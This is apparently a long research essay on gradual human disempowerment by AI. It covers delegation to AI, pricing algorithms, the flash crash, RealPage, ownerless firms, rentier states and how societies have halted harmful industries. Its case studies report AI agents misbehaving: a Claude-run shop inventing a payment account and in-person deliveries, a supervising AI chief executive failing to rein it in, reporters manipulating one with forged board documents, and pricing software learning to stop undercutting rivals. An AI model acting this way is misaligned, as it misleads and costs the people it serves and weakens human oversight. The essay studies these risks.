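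The code did not obviously get worse. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss outages and code that later becomes hard to maintain. The study included no test with planted bugs, so it provides little evidence about the fifth link, loss of oversight. Nothing stopped the shift at this company either. He and colleagues recommend that firms decide in advance which changes may go through without human involvement.

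### What people hand over in private

Individuals delegate to AI too, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to measure when this goes wrong. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading them themselves. They looked for three things: conversations that could give users false beliefs, users leaving moral judgements to the AI, and users leaving important personal decisions to it.

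Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, users had visibly acted against their own values at the AI's suggestion, such as by sending a former partner a message the AI had written and then telling the AI "it wasn't me". The true number is probably higher, since most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use.

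A test of drift should count something close to this kind of regret. The classifier is a weak point, however. Its ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. This supports the earlier point that satisfaction is a poor test, and it means that companies that train their models on approval may be rewarding risky conversations. These findings all concern individuals asking for advice, whereas a purchasing department that lets software place its orders has different reasons for doing so and usually keeps better records.

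### The $23 million book

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, the genetics book that Alexander mentions, for $1.7 million and $2.2 million. He checked the prices daily and worked out the rule each seller's program followed. Profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, to be slightly cheaper, while bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

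Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The programs went through one round a day. Ten rounds multiply a price by about 10.8, which took bordeebook's price from $2.2 million on 8 April to $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. A book that started at $100 would pass $20 million in 52 rounds.

Each rule makes sense separately. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and needed a margin because it planned to buy profnath's if anyone ordered one. Prices kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was more than 1, which neither seller could have known from its own rule. If bordeebook had added less than about 0.17% to profnath's price, prices would have fallen instead.

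The next day profnath's price was $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed. Used copies had been on sale for about $35 throughout, so nobody needed to pay millions. The episode was harmless, and the price resulted purely from the programs' interaction, without anyone intending it. It supports the idea that programs that follow their instructions can jointly produce an absurd result, but it doesn't show whether such a result can last once it costs somebody money.

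### The flash crash

A more expensive case came a year earlier, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index fell about 1,000 points from the previous day's close, much of it within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account that September. It begins with a mutual fund company that used a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price.

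Volume was a bad guide to demand. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. If this back-and-forth trading raises volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000 while real demand stays the same, the fund's program sells 2,700 contracts in the next minute instead of 900, because it sells in proportion to volume.

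An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange ended the fall by pausing trading in the futures for five seconds at 2:45:28. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover. The prices of individual shares remained erratic for some minutes, and a few shares traded for a penny or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. Within weeks regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any large company's shares that moved 10% in five minutes, and they later replaced it with price bands that adjust through the day.

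This is hopeful evidence about the sixth link, failure to stop. A five-second pause worked at the machines' speed and did almost no harm. Critch's companies would be much harder to pause, since people need what they make. Pauses can also cause problems. US markets had nearly 1,300 on 24 August 2015, and traders struggled to price funds that held the paused shares.

The flash crash also can't be counted as a case in which everyone behaved properly. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty in 2016 to market manipulation that included placing large orders he meant to cancel, and he had been doing this on the day of the crash. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed. Critch would probably reply, reasonably, that a market one trader could help crash was already unstable.

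### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting

The book and the crash were over too quickly to change anybody's cost of living. Automated petrol pricing in Germany is a slower case. Pricing software became widely available to petrol stations there in 2017, and the economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied what happened to margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost. Because they had no list of the stations that bought the software, they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often, in smaller steps, and faster after a rival's change.

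Stations with no local competitor didn't raise their margins by adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins changed little if only one adopted it, but if both did, margins rose by 28% in the 2020 version of the paper. The increase began about a year after both had switched, which suggests that the programs took time to learn that undercutting was unprofitable. If the software had been better at estimating what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too.

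One weakness of the method is that a station might change its prices more often for another reason, such as a new manager. The economists partly addressed this by using decisions made at a brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at one station.

As in the pricing experiments, customers paid more and the owners profited. A rule intended to help drivers also contributed to the rise in margins. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to the competition authority almost immediately so that drivers can find cheap fuel on their phones, but rivals' software can read the same prices.

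### Rents and RealPage

Software from RealPage, a Texas company, gave American landlords a more direct way to set prices together. It recommended a rent for each apartment, drawing on private data from competing landlords who also used it. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, described the practice in October 2022. Tenants sued, and the US Justice Department and several states followed in August 2024.

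The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that the software cost tenants in affected buildings an average of $70 a month. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim put the figure at about $25. They also found that landlords with the software responded faster to the market, as good managers would, and lowered rents more readily when demand was weak.

The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. It would let RealPage train its models on competitors' private data only if the data is at least a year old, bar it from using such data when it recommends a rent, and require it to accept a monitor. RealPage paid no fine to the department and admitted no wrongdoing. Landlords had by then agreed to pay tenants more than $140 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest of them. New York State banned landlords from setting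 rents with software like RealPage's that same autumn.

Changing the process took a news investigation, several lawsuits and about three years. Prosecutors had an advantage that they would lack in Germany, because every landlord's data passed through one identifiable company. In Gilbert's terms, RealPage filled a role that another firm could have filled. New York's rule covers anyone who takes up that role, whereas a rule that covered only RealPage would leave it open to others. Existing law in both countries mainly forbids agreements, so it is much harder to apply when separate programs learn not to undercut one another and exchange only public prices.

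### A shop run by Claude

To replace a firm's owners, and not only set its prices, software must be able to run a business. In spring 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs supplied the people who stocked the shelves. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat. It started with about $1,000 and finished with less than $800.

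Most of Claudius's mistakes came from being too accommodating. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes that staff had requested as a joke and sold them at a loss. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discounts but was offering them again within days. It also told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist, and on 1 April it claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

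In the second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash to supervise Claudius. The business expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic gave much of the credit to routine procedures, such as making the model look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The chief executive helped less, approving requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Claudius was also ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed price months ahead, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 law bans trading onion futures in the United States.

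That December, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked a version installed in their newsroom into giving away its stock, along with a games console and a live fish. It ended more than $1,000 in the red. When the AI chief executive tried to restore order, the reporters showed it forged board documents.

In 2025, these shops still depended on people, who often had to rescue them. The vending experiments showed that newer models do much better in simulation, but simulated shops don't face customers who show up with forged documents. The important result for delegation may be that a second AI system supervised the first one poorly. The shops bought snacks from ordinary wholesalers and sold them to people, and anyone in the office could have shut them down, so they weren't examples of closed loops or lost oversight.

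### Payments between machines

The Census survey covers whether a firm uses AI but not whether its customers are automated, so it can't be used to test closure. Payment records look more promising. In May 2025 Coinbase, a digital currency exchange, published a standard called x402 that lets a program pay for data or computing by itself, much as the shopping agents in Citrini's memo do. The transfers are public, but an account number doesn't show whether the account belongs to a firm's purchasing agent or a developer testing code. Even if agents made a large volume of real payments to each other, that trade could still ultimately serve people, as a steelworks' sales to other firms do.

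There are some hints that companies are buying less from other software companies and more from the few that sell AI. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying a piece of software because they could build it with AI. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 the following April. Output per developer rose 1.7-fold over those months, so the tool's cost per pull request rose about twelvefold.

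That concentrates trade, but it doesn't close a loop, because the company still sells its product to businesses that use it to serve their own customers. A closed loop would also have to cover the running costs of AI out of its own sales, and about one in five of McKinsey's respondents said that these costs had limited their use of AI.

### Can a firm have no owner?

The Production Web's companies still have shareholders and boards, at least on paper. Ordinary company law makes it difficult for a company to have neither. In Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, every director of a corporation must be human. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible because its members can agree to run it almost any way they like, including by following a program's instructions. But under the model law that many states have adopted, an LLC normally has to dissolve after 90 consecutive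 days without a member.

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that a founder could create a firm with no human behind it by setting up an LLC, binding it to follow a program, and then resigning. If a state required an LLC to have a member, two such companies could each be the other's member. Other lawyers, including Matthew Scherer, think courts would not read the statutes this way. Legislators never meant to allow such firms, but it is still uncertain whether the statutes prevent them.

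An organization with no owner can still serve people. Charitable foundations own several of Denmark's biggest companies, and nobody owns the foundations. But the foundations' human trustees have legal duties, which Bayern's company would lack.

Software can also lose its owner without special paperwork. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails subscribers, collects their payments and pays its own bills. If the record of who owns it disappeared, it would keep running as before. An owner might make the record disappear on purpose, because the government can't easily tax income it can't trace. Fagan worries that untaxed programs would undercut taxed ones. He also discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that AI agents might create other agents that nobody asked for and nobody would own.

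The tax advantage is real but may be modest. Suppose a program that files tax returns charges $50 and has costs of $40. At the US corporate rate of 21%, its owner pays $2.10 in tax on the $10 profit and keeps $7.90. A hidden rival that pays no tax could charge $47.90 and keep the same amount. A discount of about 4% would attract some customers, though perhaps not those who want to be able to sue someone if their return is wrong. If the rival's hidden owner still collects the money, the program is still serving a person, and the problem is tax evasion.

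Fagan thinks old rules of property can deal with programs that have no owner. A program that can be traced to its maker, or that runs on a server only one person uses, would belong to that person, much as a calf belongs to the cow's owner. An untraceable program running on computers rented from a large provider would belong to the first person to break its encryption and take custody of it, as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it. People would try to capture a profitable program for its income. Governments or charities could offer a bounty for one that does damage and earns little.

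Ownerless firms would not last long under his scheme, provided that people can still catch them and that the captors want the programs to do something different. A captor might well leave a profitable newsletter running as it was, collect the subscription fees and never check on it again.

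## How societies have responded to harmful economic change

One person with the right tools could capture an ownerless newsletter program, but stopping a harmful practice across a whole economy takes governments, courts and usually years of public anger. Nobody has yet had to shut down an automated economy, so the nearest evidence on the sixth link, failure to stop, comes from earlier economic changes that hurt people and from countries whose rulers did not need most of their citizens' work.

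### Why governments need people

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest argument that stopping will get harder. They think economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting, but more because none of these systems can run without people. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders, so it has practical reasons to build schools and avoid angering too many people. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to shoot. Culture has had a similar limit, because a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them.

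AI could remove governments' need for workers. Suppose a fifth of all workers go on strike. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxing people's work loses 16% of its revenue while the strike lasts. If it gets only 10% from people's work and the rest from AI companies, it loses 2%. The workers have much less bargaining power in the second case, even though their legal right to strike is the same.

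Kulveit and colleagues argue that an economy that has stopped serving people can also damage the government that might be expected to repair it. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its profits to influence laws and attitudes to smoking. They add that repairs can backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can afford food, but they then rely on a government that no longer needs them.

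The later history of tobacco is more hopeful. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 12% did in 2022, after decades of health warnings, taxes, lawsuits and indoor smoking bans. The industry lost most of its customers despite its wealth and political connections, although this took more than half a century.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form for AI agents called the "A-corp". It accepts that successful A-corps could lead to AI systems controlling much of the economy, but argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would agree that people may keep the vote, but they doubt it would be worth as much if the government did not need them.

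### Countries that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from a natural resource rather than taxes. Political scientists call their countries rentier states, a concept the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced in 1970. In theory, the rulers use the money to keep taxes low and public spending high, which dampens demands for democracy, and to buy the army's loyalty. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, predicts that AI will have the same effect. Like oil, AI takes a lot of capital to develop, is controlled by a few organisations, and could pay for a government without much help from the population.

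The most useful evidence comes from countries whose oil production declined. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil output per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. They scored democracy from 0 to 1 and compared each country with its own earlier score and with the trend among other oil producers. Scores followed that trend before the peak, but fifteen years after the peak they were about 0.09 above it. This was a real but modest gain, given that the average score in the sample was 0.37 and the highest, Denmark's in the early 1990s, was 0.92. The gain was about 0.13 among countries whose output peaked after 1980, by which time most governments had taken control of their oil industries.

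The steps in between also fit the theory. Government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP within ten years, protests for democracy became more common, and elections became more competitive. Andersen and his colleagues are cautious about the cause because other events might have coincided with the peaks. Most published studies find that oil harms democracy, but a credible minority find no effect, or even a benefit.

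These results are only partly reassuring. The citizens of these countries regained some influence, so their loss was not permanent in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense. But they regained it when the money ran short, and Drago and Laine point out that a country can't run out of AI the way it can run out of oil.

Rulers with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout that period. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality fell from 159 to 9 deaths per 1,000 births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison in *From Rents to Welfare*, argue that oil-rich rulers provide welfare when they fear being overthrown. Oman's sultan spent his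 first years in power fighting a Marxist-led rebellion.

Drago and Laine accept this explanation but don't find it comforting. A ruler who grants welfare under threat can withdraw it once the threat has passed. They also expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make revolts much less threatening.

Norway is the best-known exception to the oil curse. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with competent officials and little corruption. This suggests today's democracies could also cope with a large AI income if their institutions were already in good order. But Norway is an incomplete test, because oil provides only about 30% of the government's revenue. Norwegians pay most of the rest, and they still staff the ministries and the army.

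Kuwait seems a harder case for the theory. Oil provided 93.2% of its government's revenue in 2007/8, yet the Carnegie Endowment (2008) reported that its politics lacked the deepening autocracy one would expect. Kuwait's elected parliament regularly challenged ministers. The exception has since weakened, because the emir suspended the parliament in May 2024 for up to four years.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They would take it as a warning if that share rose towards the 30% that Norway gets from oil, or Saudi Arabia's 75%. The share would be easy to track, though statisticians would have to separate taxes on automated companies from taxes on profitable companies with large workforces.

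### The resistance that the scenarios leave out

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. People who are losing their jobs or their freedom organise, strike, protest and sometimes smash machines. Countries also adopt technology at different speeds. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's ruling party controls companies more tightly, so he doesn't expect disempowerment to spread evenly across the world.

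In his historical examples, resistance had mixed results. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed in use. The farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s were more successful. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, historians who wrote the standard account, concluded that the machines were not used as widely again.

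Resistance can also go on for decades without helping most people. Real wages in Britain stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose rapidly, as Irwin, Wu and Barez recount in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026). Jedlička thinks workers may be better placed this time, because many of those AI threatens are skilled professionals who know how to organise.

Jedlička also suggests that the backlash could arrive before the technology does. If enough people expect AI to take over, their reaction could redirect or halt its development, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. He calls this a "social singularity". He acknowledges that the authorities might suppress a revolt and come out stronger, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any unrest broke out. He also warns that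 societies' past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee another.

Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance. They propose compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, and say it is still possible to intervene. They expect such measures to be stopgaps, because the more a rule costs a company, the more it gains by evading it, and countries that hold back lose ground to those that don't. But neither they nor Jedlička estimate how strong resistance would be compared with competitive pressure. In some historical cases, one or the other was clearly stronger.

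### How the world gave up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. A company that gave them up alone would have put itself at a disadvantage, like the fish farmer who runs a filter while his neighbours don't. Producers disputed the science. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but companies kept using them elsewhere.

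In 1985, British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later tightened it, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them.

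The Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, also restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out of the treaty, so a manufacturer couldn't move to one of those countries and export from there. It gave poorer countries more time, and later money, to switch. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was releasing a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

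Rich countries took nine years after the agreement to nearly end production. Trading halts work in seconds, and the dispute over RealPage took about three years, but those involved one market or one company.

### Why climate policy has been slower

Governments also agreed on a climate treaty in 1992, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now over 60% higher than in 1990. Although the response has been late and uneven, Britain has cut its emissions by about half since 1990 and closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. The cost of solar electricity also fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023.

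The harm from CFCs was easier to see than the harm from climate change. Few people could feel the loss of ozone, but anyone could understand a map of the ozone hole and a warning about skin cancer. Climate change builds up over decades and is hard to tell from ordinary bad weather. Jedlička himself notes that people recognised the danger only after fossil fuels had become entrenched.

Replacing CFCs also required far fewer companies to change than replacing fossil fuels does. A small number of chemical firms made nearly all the CFCs, whereas almost every factory, farm and household burns fossil fuels or buys power from someone who does. CFCs were a minor part of the cost of a refrigerator, so a more expensive gas barely affected its price. Fossil fuels still provide about four-fifths of the world's energy, and for most of this period the alternatives cost much more.

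DuPont could also sell the replacement gases, though some of them turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases and governments had to restrict those too. An oil-producing state has no such easy substitute for oil. The India Forum (2024) argues that leaders who depend on oil for their political survival have no incentive to give it up, even when they can foresee losing the revenue. This is good support for Kulveit and colleagues' claim that economic interests can use the state to protect themselves.

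Because the two cases differ in all of these ways, we can't tell from them which difference matters most. Britain's factory laws help a little to answer that question. In 1833 Parliament limited children's working hours in about 3,000 textile mills and appointed four inspectors to enforce the law. The mills had many owners, who had no cheap substitute for the children. But the victims were easy to see, and some had described their injuries and exhaustion to a parliamentary committee.

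Opponents of limits on factory hours predicted that the mills would be ruined. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior calculated that mills earned their entire net profit in the last hour of the day, so a shorter day would wipe it out. Parliament limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day in 1847, and the industry kept growing. The mills did face competitive pressure, but they could withstand much more regulation than Senior thought.

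### Cheap goods and no visible victim

These conditions look bad for anyone trying to stop the Production Web. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* first tells a version of the story in which the early stages bring cheap goods and generous retirement packages, with no visible harm like an injured child or a hole in the ozone layer. The automated companies operate in nearly every industry, and their substitutes are slower, more expensive companies run by people. A government that banned the automated companies would raise prices immediately to prevent a harm that most voters had never seen.

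In version 1c, countries relax their rules to attract automated companies. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent for restricting trade with such countries. But CFCs were a small part of any country's trade, whereas these companies eventually make much of what people buy, so boycotting them would be much harder.

In Critch's story, generous retirement packages remove the people most likely to object. Most employers don't offer such packages, so a more ordinary version of the story would be easier to stop. If automated companies laid people off, there would be many visible victims within a few years, and they could still vote. Fewer companies might also have to change than it seems, because the thousands of firms that could use automated managers would all need advanced chips and AI models, which few companies make. Regulators could start with those suppliers, much as the ozone treaty dealt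 with the makers of CFCs and not with everyone who owned a refrigerator. This is also one reason Shulman is confident that governments would act if honest advisers warned them.

### Whether anyone would still be watching

Early action requires somebody to watch for slow changes. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that governments will stop watching for them. It describes a future where AI systems filter what officials see and the most upsetting news gets the most attention. An economist hired to forecast the gradual loss of people's economic power would keep getting pulled away to deal with emergencies, and would eventually leave. After enough emergencies, nobody in the department would know how to make the forecast. Officials would then have to rely even more on AI and would become even less able to question it.

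In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. The usual safeguards, such as procedures for challenging automated decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years. Sahoo chose the simulation's equations himself and did not fit them to the record of any real government. The ozone treaty also counts against the strongest form of his argument, since governments agreed to it before most people had suffered any noticeable harm. They could because scientists had spent years measuring the atmosphere without knowing whether they would find anything. Sahoo similarly recommends a budget for prevention that cannot be diverted to crises. He would also reserve some important decisions for people, even if this took longer, so that people stayed practiced at making them.

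Kulveit and colleagues could use a similar argument against Jedlička, accepting that people will resist but replying that disempowerment weakens them. Suppose competition takes away 8% of people's original influence each year, and people win some of it back. How much they win back depends on the share they have lost, which gives them a reason to fight, and the share they still have, which they need to fight with. If they win back 40% of the product of these two shares each year, their total loss levels off at about 28%, because they are then winning back about 8% a year (0.4 × 0.28 × 0.72 ≈ 0.08).

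If competition instead takes away 12% a year, people lose everything in about 26 years. The product peaks at 0.25, when people have lost half of their influence, so they can never win back more than 10% a year. Jedlička would be right about the first society and Kulveit and colleagues about the second, even though the pressure is only 50% stronger in the second. Nobody has measured either quantity in a real society.

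Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the people who resisted in these historical cases had leverage, because mill owners needed workers and governments needed soldiers and taxpayers. No society has yet tried to stop a harmful industry after its people had lost that leverage, so past successes are weak evidence about the last stages of these stories. They are more relevant to the present, when employers still need people. In 2023, for example, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI, while the studios still needed them to make shows.

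## Why these stories are harder to dramatize than takeovers

Hollywood's screenwriters could see what they stood to lose, but people mostly depend on stories to picture dangers that nobody has lived through. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch wants readers to look past "the default 'cast' of agents we use to compose our narratives". A screenwriter who did so would have neither a villain nor a hero.

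In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew, and the surviving astronaut shuts it down by pulling out its memory. The matching scene in the Production Web might be a meeting at which the directors, with profits up, vote to meet twice a year instead of four times. Kulveit and colleagues observe in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that AI risk scenarios usually portray a fairly sudden loss of control. One reason may be that a sudden loss is easier to dramatize.

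### Looking for somebody who meant it

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box with a flap that opened like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. One student described moving shapes, while the other 33 described living things, usually people, and many wrote about a fight.

Heider and Simmel designed their film to look like a chase, and a chart of steel purchases would probably not have the same effect. But companies have names, targets and lawyers, so readers can attribute intentions to them much more easily than to triangles. A reader who learns that a group of companies used up the drinking water may well assume that they wanted to. Writers on this subject also struggle to avoid the language of intention. Critch puts "care" in inverted commas when he says that competitive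 pressure doesn't care which jobs go first, and Alexander named his version after the god Moloch.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One respondent answered that it "stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society that accumulate". This is one of several answers the survey prints. Another respondent blamed unethical corporations, which can serve as villains in a story.

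Spreading the blame also weakens a reader's anger. In a 2005 experiment, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein found that people punished a wrongdoer more severely when he had already been picked out, even if they knew only his number. In the Production Web, the blame is spread across thousands of purchasing managers who each made a sensible decision. Without a culprit, people may blame themselves. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that focus group members cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely connected this with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

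### Good news without a clock

Stories change minds partly by absorbing people. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published experiments in which students read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs the story implied, such as the belief that psychiatric patients need closer supervision, and noticed fewer false notes. Whether they thought the story was true made little difference. Green and Brock mostly measured absorption rather than controlling it, so people who already agreed may have found the story easier to get into.

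A takeover story can centre on an attacker, a victim and a single afternoon. Version 1a of the Production Web has no named characters, and things get better for most of the story. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano briefly describes drones attacking badly defended cities to steal, kidnap and extort. He calls this terrifying, but adds in brackets that it never gets that terrifying, because people work hard to fix the problem first. That is fair to his characters, who are competent, but it removes the story's best action scene.

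Pleasant scenes can still be tense. Alfred Hitchcock explained suspense with two people chatting about baseball while a bomb ticks under their table. Even their chat is gripping if the audience knows the bomb will go off at one o'clock and can see a clock showing a quarter to. A multipolar failure story has a similar danger but no set time for the disaster. Giving a date may not help much. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people possible arrival dates for transformative AI ranging from 2026 to 2060, and earlier dates made them only slightly more worried, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

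### Does a reader need one victim?

Writers often hear that one suffering child moves people more than a million do. The usual evidence is an experiment in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). People who had just earned $5 for filling in a questionnaire could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, compared with $1.14 for those who read statistics about hunger in Africa.

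This result has not held up well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, records one attempt to repeat the experiment, a failed one that Maier and colleagues published in 2024. Whether people read about one victim or about statistics explained essentially none of the variation in what they gave, and at most about 0.3%. *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), which pooled 41 earlier results, found an average correlation of only 0.05. The effect was most reliable for appeals with features such as a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for her situation. When Maier and colleagues allowed for unpublished, unsuccessful experiments, the correlation fell to 0.002.

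Research on the number of victims is more mixed. *Helping one or helping many?*, which combined 41 studies of 13,259 people, found that larger groups of victims tended to get less help. But Meier, in *Compassion for all*, found that appeals for larger groups raised more money on the fundraising site GoFundMe, perhaps because donors there see several appeals side by side. Someone reading a failure story usually sees only that one. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* found that larger groups got less help only from people who were not environmentalists. If the same is true for AI, researchers who test their stories on one another will underestimate how much other readers need a story to focus on one person.

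The most relevant experiment used stories about AI itself. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes how 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about a danger such as deepfakes or harmful chatbots. Some stories followed one victim, and others gave statistics. All of them raised concern. Those with one victim raised it more, but only by 0.06 on the researchers' scale. Readers also found them more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference. (One caption in the post says the reverse, apparently by mistake.)

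The most compelling story had a hypothetical future victim, killed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, so a writer can invent a victim for the Production Web too. The victim may not even need much of a biography. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) describes an experiment in which a charity was raising money to build a house for a family. Donors gave more if they heard that the charity had already chosen the family than if they heard it would choose later, although neither group learned anything about the family. Given the failed replications, though, a writer shouldn't expect a single victim to make much difference to what readers do.

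### Gradual harm still worries people

Slow change is hard to see even in real data. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, researchers showed some people a town's winter temperatures over many years and others whether its lake had frozen each winter. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account of the same work, explains that the two sets of data had equally strong trends. People who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more, and even that the temperature had changed more. Across 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw the lake data would give the higher rating about 61% of the time.

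A writer could borrow this method. Readers may not react to news that directors reviewed 60% of large contracts one year and 55% the next, but they might react to a list showing whether any person read the company's biggest contract each year: yes, yes, yes, no, yes, no, no. Though accurate, the list might make gradual disempowerment look like a coup. Follow-up work on the lake suggested that people saw a sudden break where the underlying change was steady.

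No study seems to have compared readers' reactions to sudden and gradual versions of the same AI catastrophe. The closest studies suggest that a gradual story is no less worrying. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate their concern about 16 possible problems. Handing more and more control to AI ranked seventh and superintelligence thirteenth, though the margins of error overlapped. Half of the participants also read a longer description of each problem, and the one for superintelligence ended with the possible end of all life on Earth. Across all 16 problems, the longer descriptions raised concern by only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which could be chance.

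AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll in which each person read one of eleven arguments and estimated the danger before and after. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised estimates most, followed by those about dangerous new agents. The first result seems promising for Critch, but an argument about interactions among many agents was among the weakest. The researchers call the poll scrappy, which is fair, since people rated a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music the third most compelling.

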